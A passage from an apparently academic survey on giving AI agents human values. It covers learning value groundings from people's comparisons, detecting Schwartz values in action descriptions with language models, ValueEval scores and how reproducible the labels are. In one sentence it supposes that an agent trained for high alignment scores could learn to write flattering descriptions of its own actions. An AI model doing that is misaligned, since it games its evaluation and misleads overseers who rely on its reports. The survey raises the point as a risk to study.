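Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in multicultural societies. None of their experiments tests it, because the simulated people share a grounding by design and the researchers wrote the value comparisons for the Swiss data. A designer could test it by asking many people about the same pairs of actions before fitting a model. If the answers split into two groups, she could learn a grounding for each group or treat the value as two separate values. The later paper suggests individual groundings for future research, but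 these would require more answers from each person.

### The cost of comparisons and the list of values

If a person needed one minute to compare two ways of fighting the fire, 10,000 comparisons would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. She would probably need longer, since each course of action in that experiment has 50 steps.

Far fewer answers would be enough if the value depends linearly on a known set of features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that people then need to compare only one more course of action than there are features, provided the courses of action are well chosen. Their worked example had two features and needed three routes. The road network had three features, so four routes could have been enough. However, designers usually don't know in advance whether a value is linear, and some values, such as professionalism in a fire, are not.

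Whether people can answer the questions also matters. PbMORL can require preferences under any combination of weights, so someone might have to say what she would choose if she cared 37% about safety. With the new method in the conference paper, people answer questions only about their own priorities and their understanding of each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still say that it must work with fewer questions before people could use it in practice.

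Finally, all these methods start from a list of values that someone else has drawn up. If the list for rail travel leaves out safety at night, a woman who avoids long waits at empty stations may appear to care about comfort. The agent could still predict her choices, but it would misunderstand the reason for them and might send her to an empty station with a comfortable waiting room. Adding safety to the list would require new comparisons, because the answers about comfort don't show which stations people consider safe.

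## The case for detecting values in descriptions of actions

A language model's training text includes many accounts of long waits at empty stations, so the model can link such a wait to safety without any new comparisons from travellers. It can check a description of an action for any value that has a written definition, including values that no survey has covered.

De la Cruz and colleagues propose labelling each available action using a short text about its objectives and implications. A language system extracts the values from the text and determines how the action affects each of them. For the more expensive, cleaner car, the text might mention lower emissions and an empty savings account. The system should then return a plus for universalism–nature and a minus for personal security.

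### From word lists to trained classifiers

In the oldest tools for finding values in text, experts list the words that go with each value, and a program counts how often they occur. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this method with someone who writes that his goal since childhood has been to become a pilot. A dictionary that lists "goal" under self-direction labels the sentence as self-direction. It would give the same label to a sergeant's statement that his goal is total obedience.

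Trained classifiers take the whole sentence into account. People label many texts by hand, and a program learns to reproduce their labels. Most of these programs build on BERT or a similar language model, which converts each word into numbers that depend on the surrounding words. Researchers then fine-tune the model, meaning they continue its training on the labelled texts. Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments*, date the first automatic detection of the values behind arguments to 2022, when researchers fine-tuned BERT for the task. In their own study, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo written instructions instead of training it, and it did almost as well as the fine-tuned BERT. Adding labelled examples to the instructions helped, but adding explanations written by a language model did not.

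Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez (2025), in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making*, put a classifier of this kind inside an agent. They started from the decision model of Karanik and colleagues, which gives the agent its labels as a prepared list, but they object that such an agent depends on someone who may be biased to interpret its actions. Their agent reads a description of each option instead. BERT processes the description, and a small neural network turns the result into nineteen numbers, one for each value in Schwartz's longer list. The numbers can be negative, so the agent can also account for demotion, which the original model left out. The agent combines the promoted values into one total and the demoted values into another, then subtracts the second from the first.

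The classifier learned from texts that people had labelled, so their judgement still shapes its output. But the labels came from dozens of trained annotators rather than one designer, which gives some protection against individual bias. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez do not report how often the classifier is right. They mention one suspicious result from a simulated election, where the classifier found demoted values in a summary of the Conservative Party's ideology but none in a summary of the Labour Party's.

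### Specifications drawn from a theory's own texts

A classifier trained on nineteen values can detect only those nineteen, but a large language model can follow definitions supplied with the text. De la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, who made the 2026 proposal, had already tried this in *Value Lens* (2025). Their system uses a language model in three roles. In the first, it reads academic papers about a theory of values and writes a specification of each value, with a description, keywords and examples, which human experts then correct. In the second, it receives the specifications and a text and lists the values it finds in the text. In the third, it grades how strongly the text supports or opposes each of those values and gives its reasons.

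The 2026 architecture organises the same work into three modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Value conceptualisation | Turns the theory's texts into specifications, which experts may inspect and change |
| Value detection | Lists the values in a text, then grades each one and justifies the grade |
| User interaction | Takes in the text and displays the values, grades, evidence and reasons |

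A coordinating program passes information between the modules and updates the specifications when someone changes the collection of source papers. Expert review is now optional. To use another theory, a designer would supply different papers.

The published specifications show why a review is still worthwhile. For achievement, the model listed keywords such as success and ambition, and examples such as getting a promotion or completing a marathon. It also listed status and prestige, which Schwartz's theory puts under power. A text about buying a watch to impress colleagues could therefore be labeled as achievement instead of power. An expert who noticed the mistake could fix it for all later texts by correcting the specification once.

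De la Cruz and colleagues demonstrate the system on a short text by someone who used to want to climb the corporate ladder. The writer has realised that "personal fulfilment matters more than titles or paychecks" and now associates success with balance and happiness. The detection step identified two values, achievement from the writer's former goal and self-direction from the passages about fulfilment, balance and happiness.

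The grading step then chose from seven categories:

| Symbol | Grade | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| +++ | Strong support | An urgent defence of the value, which is central to the message |
| + | Mild support | A positive mention without much detail or insistence |
| o | Neutral | A factual, balanced mention that neither supports nor opposes the value |
| – | Mild resistance | Indirect or cautious doubt about the value |
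| ––– | Strong resistance | Direct and forceful criticism of the value |
| ± | Reframing | A shift in the value's meaning or context, without open support or opposition |
| ∅ | No values | Factual or technical text without evaluative statements |

It rated achievement as mildly resisted because the writer presents the ladder as a former goal that fulfilment has replaced. It rated self-direction as strongly supported because the writer values personal growth and autonomy above external achievements.

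These grades are sensible, but others would be too. The writer has only changed what counts as success, which fits the definition of reframing quite well. Happiness could count as evidence for hedonism, and the remark about paychecks could count as resistance to power–resources. The system detected neither value, and a value missed at the detection step never gets graded.

An agent also has to convert the grades into numbers to calculate an alignment score. The five grades from strong support to strong resistance could become 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, but it is not obvious what number reframing should get. De la Cruz and colleagues do not propose a conversion. They mention ongoing work to build the architecture into a broader decision model.

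### The ValueEval data

Researchers usually test value detection on data from ValueEval, a series of competitions. Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of Touché 2024* that the 2024 competition used 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages, which they split into 74,231 sentences and translated into English. More than 70 experts on values marked passages, chose the values that each passage refers to most, and recorded whether the passage presents each value as attained or constrained. For example, a passage about making something safer would present security as attained, and one about obstructing safety would present it as constrained.

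About 51% of the sentences refer to at least one value. Societal security appears in 8.6% of sentences and humility in 0.2%, so programs have very few examples of humility to learn from.

The annotators often disagreed. Kiesel and colleagues measured their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.546 overall and 0.409 for the English texts. Team leaders then discussed the disputed sentences with their annotators and settled on one set of labels. If a program's label differs from the final one, the program may be wrong, or its label may match one that an annotator chose but the team did not keep.

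Plain accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no decisions, would be misleading here because most sentences lack most values. A program that never detected anything would be right about 97% of the time. Researchers therefore use precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's labels that match the annotators' labels, and recall is the share of the annotators' labels that the program finds. F1 combines the two:

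F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotators assigned 10 labels to a set of sentences, and a program assigned 16, of which 5 match. The program's recall is 5/10 (50%), its precision is 5/16 (about 31%), and its F1 is about 0.38. Micro F1 is calculated from the pooled labels for all values. Macro F1 is the average of each value's F1, so humility counts as much as societal security.

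### The 2026 test

De la Cruz and colleagues removed the labels from 7,600 ValueEval texts and asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to restore them:

| Model | Micro F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 0.341 | 44.8% | 27.5% |
| Gpt-oss | 0.336 | 33.2% | 34.0% |
| Llama4-scout | 0.328 | 48.1% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.323 | 30.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.322 | 27.5% | 39.1% |

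For every 100 labels that the annotators assigned, Gemma3 found about 45 and added about 118 that they had not. Qwen3 assigned fewer labels, finding about 28 and adding about 43. Both models still scored well above guesswork. If the sample has the same mix of values as the whole dataset, a program that always answered "societal security" would have a micro F1 of about 0.16.

The test may have been easier than the full task. De la Cruz and colleagues describe every text in the dataset as having one or more values, although nearly half of the sentences have none. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) count 14,904 sentences in the validation portion, which is used to check models during development. About 49% of these have no label, so roughly 7,600 do. The 2026 test therefore seems to have used only sentences with values. If so, it did not measure how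 often the models falsely detect values in sentences that have none. An agent would meet many such sentences in descriptions of routine actions.

De la Cruz and colleagues conclude from the narrow range of scores that the architecture's design matters more than the differences between leading models. But all five models used the same architecture, so they can't tell from this test how much it contributed. The difficulty of the data could also explain why the scores are so close. The researchers could separate these explanations by running the same models with a simple prompt or leaving out one component at a time, which they list as future work.

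Yeste and Rosso provide some indirect support for the design. They gave models short passages from a collection of definitions, annotation guidelines and contrasts between similar values. Every type of model improved when they simply added the most relevant passages to the input. Random passages from the same collection did not help large language models as much. Written specifications of values can therefore be useful, though this doesn't show that a model can write good ones by itself.

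The average also hides large differences between values. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues report F1 scores for each value from the earlier Value Lens system, which used Llama 4 Scout and had nearly the same overall score as that model in the 2026 test. For comparison, they give the scores of Hierocles of Alexandria, the best trained system in their comparison:

| Value | Value Lens | Hierocles of Alexandria |
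|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Tradition | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conformity–rules | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Power–resources | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Security–personal | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Humility | 0.10 | 0.00 |

In the car buyer's case, Value Lens would probably detect the purchase's effect on the environment but often miss its effect on her personal security. In those cases, the clean car would appear to have a benefit and no drawback.

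### Trained systems and higher scores on other data

*Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché* (Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes the only 2024 ValueEval entry that used the order of the sentences. The others classified each sentence by itself. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues give it a micro F1 of 0.390, compared with 0.328 for Value Lens and 0.307 for a fine-tuned BERT model. The comparison is only approximate, because the competition ranked teams on a separate test portion whose labels it withheld, while Value Lens used sentences from the validation portion.

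*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) achieves much higher scores. The system has a small fine-tuned model label a text five times. It accepts any value that appears in more than 80% of the answers and rejects any that appears in fewer than 20%. It uses a larger model to classify the uncertain values in between, usually three or four out of twenty, based on their definitions and the text. Because the larger model is given only a few definitions, its input shrinks from about 2,400 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 450.

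Zhu and colleagues tested the system on data from the 2023 competition:

| System | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 2024 sentences | 0.31 |
| Gemma3 in the 2026 architecture | 2024 sentences | 0.34 |
| Hierocles of Alexandria | 2024 sentences | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 2023 arguments | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o with various prompts | 2023 arguments | 0.52 to 0.58 |
| Best competition entry | 2023 arguments | 0.56 |
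| EAVIT with GPT-4o | 2023 arguments | 0.69 |

The scores for the two datasets are not comparable. According to *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2024), the older data has 9,324 arguments, which crowdworkers rather than experts labelled with 54 detailed values. The competition grouped these into 20 categories, while the later data uses 19 values. Each argument states a conclusion, whether the speaker is for or against it, and a reason. For example, one speaker supports protecting privacy online because fraudsters exploit leaked personal information. The reason usually gives a program definite content to classify, while a sentence from the middle of a news article may depend on the sentences before it. Fine-tuned BERT models score about 0.10 higher on the arguments than on the later data.

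However, EAVIT shows that combining a trained model with a general one can work better than either alone. Zhu and colleagues also found a likely cause of false detections. When they asked GPT-4o and its smaller version about one value at a time, the models answered yes more than 60% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to about 40%.

Yeste and Rosso (2026) used the newer sentences to compare trained classifiers with three language models of 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters that were not trained for the task. Larger models were not reliably better. Giving the classifiers the whole document instead of one sentence raised their macro F1 by 0.025 to 0.038 but did not consistently help the language models.

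None of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026. Current models understand language much better than GPT-4o, so they might well score higher. A near-perfect score is unlikely, though, because the annotators disagreed with each other. Even a perfect score in the 2026 test would show only that a model can tell which values a sentence refers to.

### Values that a text mentions and values that an action affects

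An agent also needs to determine whether an action promotes or demotes a value. Suppose one description says that a dam will restore a wetland and another says that a second dam will destroy it. Both refer to universalism–nature, so a program that gives both descriptions that label gets full marks in the 2026 test, but an agent could not use these labels to choose between the dams.

The dataset records direction by labeling values as attained or constrained, and the 2024 competition had a separate task for predicting these labels. De la Cruz and colleagues did not use them to check their grades. Yeste and Rosso merged the two labels because they were studying only the presence of values. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which works with the same nineteen values, likewise instructs its language models to report a value whether it is attained or constrained.

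Other evidence suggests that models can often tell whether a short, clear statement supports or opposes a value. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model to make this judgement and tested it on 200 questionnaire items. It was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Always answering "supports" would have been right 73% of the time, because 146 of the items supported the value. Real descriptions of actions are likely to be harder, since questionnaire authors write each item to express a particular value.

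How strongly a value applies is harder to judge than whether it is present. *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* used language models to analyse transcripts of deliberations. The models agreed strongly with human coders on which values the participants raised, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.808, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but agreement was mixed when they ranked the values or rated their importance. Success at detecting values therefore can't replace a test of the seven grades. De la Cruz and colleagues leave human validation of the scale to future work.

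Even if people validated the grades, they would confirm only that the system correctly identifies the writer's attitude to a value, which can differ from the action's effect on that value. Value Lens instructs the grading model to look at emphasis, emotional tone, framing, repetition, the placement of remarks and normative language. These are good clues to what the writer thinks, but an action's effect depends on what happens when someone carries it out.

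A haulage company might write that it cares deeply about children's safety and regrets having to send its lorries past a school. The company expresses support for safety while describing an action that demotes it. A manager might do the opposite, complaining that safety rules are a nuisance but announcing that he will fit guard rails anyway, which promotes safety.

The corporate-ladder text doesn't describe an action. Its writer may have turned down a promotion, changed careers or stayed in the same job with a new outlook. These choices would affect her achievement and self-direction differently, but the text fits all of them and would get the same grades whichever one she made.

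The labels for attained and constrained values are closer to what an agent needs, because annotators can apply them to reported events. However, Kiesel and colleagues label a value as attained if the text presents it as something that is or should be attained. A sentence demanding safer streets can therefore count as attaining security even if the streets are no safer. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez trained their classifier on these labels and treat its output as the promotion and demotion of values. They also want the descriptions to reflect the motives and objectives behind an action, which may differ from its effects.

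### Three descriptions of closing bank accounts

Even if we ask about an action's effects, the answer can depend on how someone describes the action. For example, a bank's software might propose closing 2,000 accounts because their transfers resemble a known pattern of fraud. It might estimate that 200 of the accounts belong to fraudsters and 1,800 to ordinary customers who send money to relatives abroad. Customers would have to wait six weeks for their balances.

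The texts below are invented, and the grades are the ones that the definitions in the seven-category scale would suggest:

| Writer | Description | Likely grade for personal security |
|---|---|---|
| The fraud department | The bank is protecting its customers' savings by closing accounts that match a known pattern of fraud. | Support |
| A consumer group | The bank is locking 1,800 innocent people out of their own money, and many of them will be unable to pay their rent. | Strong resistance |
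| The IT department | The bank is closing 2,000 accounts. It will release the balances after six weeks. | No values |

Suppose the agent values personal security and leaving the accounts open scores 0. It would close the accounts after reading the fraud department's text and leave them open after reading the consumer group's, even though closing them would have the same consequences in both cases.

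Requiring neutral language would not solve the problem. The IT department's text, the most neutral of the three, is factual and contains no evaluative statements, so by the scale's definition it expresses no values. Yet six weeks without access to one's money is a serious harm. A language model might work out the harm anyway, but only by ignoring the definition and making its own prediction.

A complete description would mention both the protection and the harm. The scale has no grade for this, because an action can make some people more secure and others less so without changing what security means. The grader would have to decide which effect is larger, which requires knowing how many people would lose their savings if the accounts stayed open. None of the three texts gives this number.

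Ye and colleagues base their method on people's tendency to describe the same thing differently. In their example of a plan for a new park, people who value pleasure emphasise recreation, while people who value economic efficiency focus on the cost. Using these differences to measure the writers' values is reasonable, but they are a source of error for an agent determining what the park would do.

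### Who writes the description

De la Cruz and colleagues recommend generating a description of each action but do not say who should generate it. If designers write the descriptions in advance, they have the same problem with unforeseen actions as they do with a fixed table. They no longer choose the plus or minus themselves, but they can still influence it by how they word a description and which consequences they mention.

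The people who propose an action usually know the most about it, but they also want it approved. The bank's fraud department could get a better grade by making its proposal sound more appealing. It could do this without lying, by leaving out the 1,800 ordinary customers.

An agent can describe its own actions while it runs, and must do so to work without human help. It then depends on its own predictions, as an agent that uses formulas does, even if the language system reads the descriptions well. Training the agent to achieve high alignment scores is also risky, because the agent could learn to write more flattering descriptions instead of choosing better actions.

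The description may also set the baseline. Closing the accounts may get a different grade when the text compares it with leaving them open than when the text compares it with calling each customer first. If the text doesn't mention an alternative, the language model has to supply one, and nobody will know which one it used unless its justification mentions it.

### Replies open to defenders

Defenders can answer the objection about attitudes by having the system assess instead how an action would change each value for the people affected, compared with a stated alternative. De la Cruz and colleagues separate detection from grading, so they could make this change by replacing only the grading prompt and the scale.

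In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025) built a system that scores actions on six values, including security, curiosity and fairness. It reads a description of a situation and the possible actions, then gives each action a number from −1 to 1 for each value. A risky action that greatly reduces safety gets a score near −1, whatever the writer thinks of safety. The researchers trained the system on 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 scored actions that GPT-4 generated. They had language models identify the values again from the descriptions alone, discarded unclear cases, and had people review the rest.

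In a test of recognising values in scenarios, 66.7% of the system's scores were within 0.2 of the reference scores, and its average error was 0.19. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the general models compared, came that close for 51.6% of the scores. This shows that a small trained network can learn to score values directly. But GPT-4 produced the reference scores and people checked them, so the test measures agreement with reviewed opinions, not with the actual results of actions. An error of less than 0.2 can also change the sign of a weak effect, for example from +0.1 to −0.05.

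The low F1 scores may also understate how well a classifier would do on descriptions of actions. ValueEval's sentences come from articles and manifestos that were not written to be easy to classify. Someone describing actions for an agent can state who gains, who loses and by how much, and can avoid pronouns and allusions that make sense only in context. This is plausible but needs testing. Researchers could collect descriptions of actions with known outcomes, ask the people affected how each action served or harmed a value, and compare their answers with the system's labels.

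Defenders can add that people also depend on descriptions. Someone who rates two travel routes on paper sees only the features that the survey mentions, and a different selection might change her answer. A designer who fills in a fixed table also has a description in mind, even if she never writes it down. If the description is written down, critics can read it and object to what it leaves out. They can also check the system's reasons, such as its remark that the writer on the corporate ladder had given up a former goal. But those reasons refer back to the text, so they can't reveal consequences that the text omits.

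To limit any one writer's influence, designers could require a fixed form for describing every action, listing the people affected, the expected benefits and harms for each group, the likelihood of each, and the alternative. They could also ask writers with opposing interests for separate descriptions and compare the resulting labels. If the fraud department's and the consumer group's descriptions received opposite labels for personal security, the bank's software could delay closing the accounts until someone finds out how many customers would miss their rent.

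## Whether the same action gets the same labels twice

If the fraud department's and the consumer group's descriptions get opposite labels, the bank learns something only if the difference comes from the descriptions. A system that sometimes labels the same text differently might have given the consumer group's text a plus on another day. De la Cruz and colleagues therefore want labels to be replicable, but that word can refer to four different tests. A designer can run the same system again, put another model into the same design, reword the instructions, or ask independent people to label the action without seeing the system's answer. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another:

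| Method | Run it again | Change the model | Reword the instructions | Ask independent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | Always returns the same label | Involves no model | Designers who receive another definition of the value may enter other labels | Another designer may write a different table |
| Formula for predicted outcomes | Returns the same label for the same prediction, though random simulations vary a little | Another predictive model may forecast a different outcome | Another formula for the same value may reverse the sign | Another community may choose a different formula |
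| Labels learned from people | Returns the same label until someone retrains the program | Another network may differ on actions unlike those that people compared | People may answer a reworded question differently | Another group may give different answers |
| Detection in descriptions | May vary, even at the least random setting | Another model may assign many other labels | New wording can change the labels | People may disagree with the system and with one another |

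Looking up a cell in a fixed table always gives the same value, but that value is one designer's judgement. In the garbage game, a critic who rates walking past garbage at −0.4 for civility, instead of the original 0, creates a different table whose values are just as repeatable.

### The same system run again

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how it selects one. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Fixing a number called the seed is supposed to make the random draws repeatable.

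De la Cruz and colleagues ran Gemma3 on their 7,600 test texts under four settings:

| Temperature | Seed | Micro F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 0.3406 | 44.8% | 27.5% |
| 1 | Not fixed | 0.3414 | 44.9% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 42 | 0.3407 | 44.7% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 123 | 0.3391 | 44.6% | 27.4% |

De la Cruz and colleagues infer that their instructions restrict the model's answers so tightly that randomness has almost no effect. The scores fit that explanation, but each score covers thousands of texts, and F1 would stay the same if a second run corrected 300 labels and spoiled 300 others. Errors that cancel out across the dataset still matter to an agent that has to label one action. Counting how many labels the runs share would show whether individual labels are stable, but the paper reports only the scores.

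*Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) reports how often labels stayed the same in a related task, classifying relations within arguments. Three language models each did the task three times. Depending on the model, 81% to 89% of the items got the same label in all three runs.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws, but the output can still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model performs many additions to calculate its probabilities. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its chips group the additions differently depending on the batch's size. The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change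 which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the rest of the text can then diverge. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the final answers that programs extract from the text also vary.

Rounding is only part of the explanation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a repeated computation can give identical results every time if the batch stays the same. Users see variation because other people's requests change the batch. Engineers have written software that makes each result independent of the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some serving systems have begun to adopt it. The same paper cites evidence that outputs are also affected by the number format and by the type and quantity of chips, so a laboratory that repeats an experiment on other hardware may get somewhat different labels.

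For value detection, near-ties should be most common in borderline cases, such as whether to add personal security to the list for the clean car. A label that changes between runs is therefore a useful warning that the case may be borderline. *EAVIT* sends a value to a larger model when repeated answers differ on it.

A designer could also make the labels perfectly repeatable by storing the first answer for each description and reusing it. But if that answer was wrong, the system would repeat the error every time the description came up, as a fixed table would.

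A learned scoring function doesn't change once training has finished, but training again on the same answers can produce a different function. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites studies in which small numerical differences during training caused about as much variation as a new random seed. A formula gives different results between runs only if the predictions it uses differ. Two sets of 500 simulations of a tax code will have slightly different average scores for equality, which could reverse the label if the code's effect on equality is close to zero.

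### Equal scores and equal labels

De la Cruz and colleagues tested five models, which had F1 scores between 0.322 and 0.341. They take this as evidence that designers can use different models in the architecture without losing much accuracy. That may be right, but a designer who replaces one model with another also needs to know whether the agent's labels will change, and she can't learn that from similar F1 scores.

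Suppose annotators assigned one value to each of 100 sentences, and two detectors each guess one value per sentence. One detector is right only about sentences 1 to 34, and the other only about sentences 35 to 68. Each has 34% precision, 34% recall and an F1 of 0.34, but they disagree on all of the first 68 sentences. If their wrong guesses on the last 32 also differ, they disagree on all 100.

Even the share of decisions on which they agree would look reassuring. With nineteen values, each detector makes 1,900 yes-or-no decisions. The two differ on only 200 of them, so they agree on 89%, mostly because both leave out the same values. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect by chance:

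κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each detector returns yes in 100 of 1,900 decisions, or about 5%. Two detectors that returned yes at random at that rate would agree about 90% of the time. These two agree 89.5% of the time, slightly less than chance would predict, so kappa is (0.895 − 0.900)/(1 − 0.900), or about −0.06. Correcting for chance also made a large difference in *Same question, different history* (2026), where two models agreed on 97% of their judgements about some 62,000 texts, but kappa was only 0.60 because the label was rare.

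Calculating kappa between two models' labels for the same texts, separately for each value, would show whether the models are interchangeable. A version of kappa can also show whether two models make mistakes on the same items. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, explains that this comparison also needs a correction for chance agreement, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated. If two value detectors tend to fail on the same descriptions, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct.

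The published scores already show that some of the five models gave very different labels. Recall divided by precision gives the number of labels a model assigned for each one the annotators assigned. For every 100 of the annotators' labels, Llama4-scout assigned about 194 and Qwen3 about 70. Even if Llama4-scout assigned every label that Qwen3 did, Qwen3 would have missed about 124 of Llama4-scout's 194. An agent that switched from Llama4-scout to Qwen3 would therefore lose most of its labels, although its F1 would fall by less than 0.01.

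Other comparisons also show large differences between models. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini labeled 588 human-written story morals with Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o found none of these values in 35.9% of the morals, and Gemini found none in 4.8%. For at least 31% of the morals, Gemini found a value and GPT-4o found none. The paper compared these morals with ones written by language models, and both annotators ranked the differences between the two groups in the same order. That agreement may be enough for a study of averages, but an agent needs labels for individual actions.

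A model also tends to agree with itself more than with other models, so repeating a run is an easier test than changing the model. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models looked for psychological themes such as self-esteem and seeking recognition. Agreement among the models, with kappas from about 0.42 to 0.61 depending on the theme, was consistently lower than each model's agreement with itself.

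### Another wording of the instructions

A rule can keep its meaning while its wording changes. For example, "the description must mention the people harmed" and "the description must not leave out the people harmed" demand the same thing. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested the effect of such changes on six language models from three providers, which judged Korean support dialogues by a set of rules. These are the average kappas between models from different providers on one set of dialogues:

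| Form of the rule | Rules in Korean | Rules in English |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.752 | 0.766 |
| Negative | 0.621 | 0.676 |
| With a condition | 0.675 | 0.736 |
| With an exception | 0.696 | 0.747 |

Agreement was 0.13 lower in Korean and 0.09 lower in English when the rule was worded negatively rather than positively, so at least some models must have changed their verdicts. The rules concerned customer support rather than values, but a definition of a value is also an instruction to classify a text, so its wording may affect the labels too.

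More direct evidence comes from value detection, where GPT-4o's answer was yes much less often when Zhu and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step.

In the architecture of de la Cruz and colleagues, a language model writes the specifications of the values from academic papers. Adding a paper about tradition could therefore lead the model to reword its specification of achievement, which might change the labels of actions unrelated to tradition. A designer could prevent this by freezing the specifications and relabelling a fixed set of action descriptions before accepting a new version.

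A model can give consistent labels when the prompt is reworded and still be inaccurate. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) compared language models at detecting moralising in texts, and the models that classified worst were the most consistent across prompts. A model that assigned societal security to every description would be useless, even though it would pass every repetition test.

### How far people agree

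Researchers usually measure agreement among the annotators of value data with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Suppose two people decide whether each of ten arguments appeals to security. Both say yes to one argument and no to seven, and each says yes to a different one of the remaining two. They disagree on 20% of the arguments. Of their 20 answers, 4 are yes and 16 are no, so two answers drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 4 × 16/(20 × 19), or about 34%. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.34, or about 0.41. The two people agree on eight of the ten arguments, but on only one of the three where either of them found the value.

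The annotators of the ValueEval data reached similar levels. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, had three crowdworkers check each of 5,270 arguments for 54 values. For each value, the crowdworkers had to imagine asking the speaker why the stated reason was good, and decide whether the speaker might answer that it is good to be creative, for example, or to have a safe country. The later data sets extended this work:

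| Texts | Annotators | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments in the 2022 data | Crowdworkers, 54 values | 0.49 |
| 4,780 arguments added for the 2023 competition | Crowdworkers, 54 values | 0.41 |
| Articles and manifestos in the 2024 data, all nine languages | Experts, 19 values | 0.55 |
| The Greek texts among them | Experts, 19 values | 0.70 |
| The English texts among them | Experts, 19 values | 0.41 |
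| The German texts among them | Experts, 19 values | 0.37 |

Kiesel and colleagues averaged the 2022 figure over the values, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

People sometimes agree more when the task is narrower. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators decided which of Schwartz's values a text expressed and whether it supported or opposed them. Their kappa was 0.75 for the presence of a value and 0.81 when the direction counted too. The study's automatic judge, which used two versions of GPT-4.1, reached about 0.62 against human labels on 240 examples. These results are encouraging for labeling whether a text supports or opposes a value, though two annotators are a small sample.

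How reliable the labels appear also depends on how agreement is measured. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve people chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in 1,000 short Russian texts, two people per text. Two language models had already settled on a reference label for each text. At least one of the two people chose that label for 95% of the texts, which could be cited as evidence that the labels are sound. Both people chose it for only 61%, which could be cited as evidence that more than a third of the labels are disputed. The two people chose the same value as each other for 62% of the texts (kappa 0.58).

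Approving a label is easier still. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), twelve graduate students checked labels that a language model had given to moral dilemmas, and the average agreement for Schwartz's values was 83.5%. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and people who see a plausible label may accept it without considering what they would have chosen themselves. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three people judged whether the values, rights and duties that systems had attached to 100 situations were relevant. Pairs of them agreed 90% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.07. This suggests that they accepted nearly everything as relevant and would have agreed about as often by chance. When they judged whether the systems had correctly marked the direction of a value, agreement was 86% and kappa was 0.35.

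### Mistakes or different understandings

Researchers disagree about what a low alpha means. Kiesel and colleagues (2022) attributed most of the disagreement between annotators to the difficulty of considering 54 values at once, and said that annotators sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. They expected that training annotators on the most disputed arguments would help. They also used a program to combine the three sets of answers into one set of labels to treat as correct. For the 2023 data, one expert then reviewed 727 arguments on which the crowdworkers had disagreed, according to *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*.

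In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) regard disagreement as natural because people can interpret the values behind an argument differently. Their example, from the same data, is an argument that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked it to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone equal opportunities. Another linked it to achievement and personal security, perhaps because the system deals with problems more effectively. Both interpretations are reasonable, so overruling either annotator would discard information.

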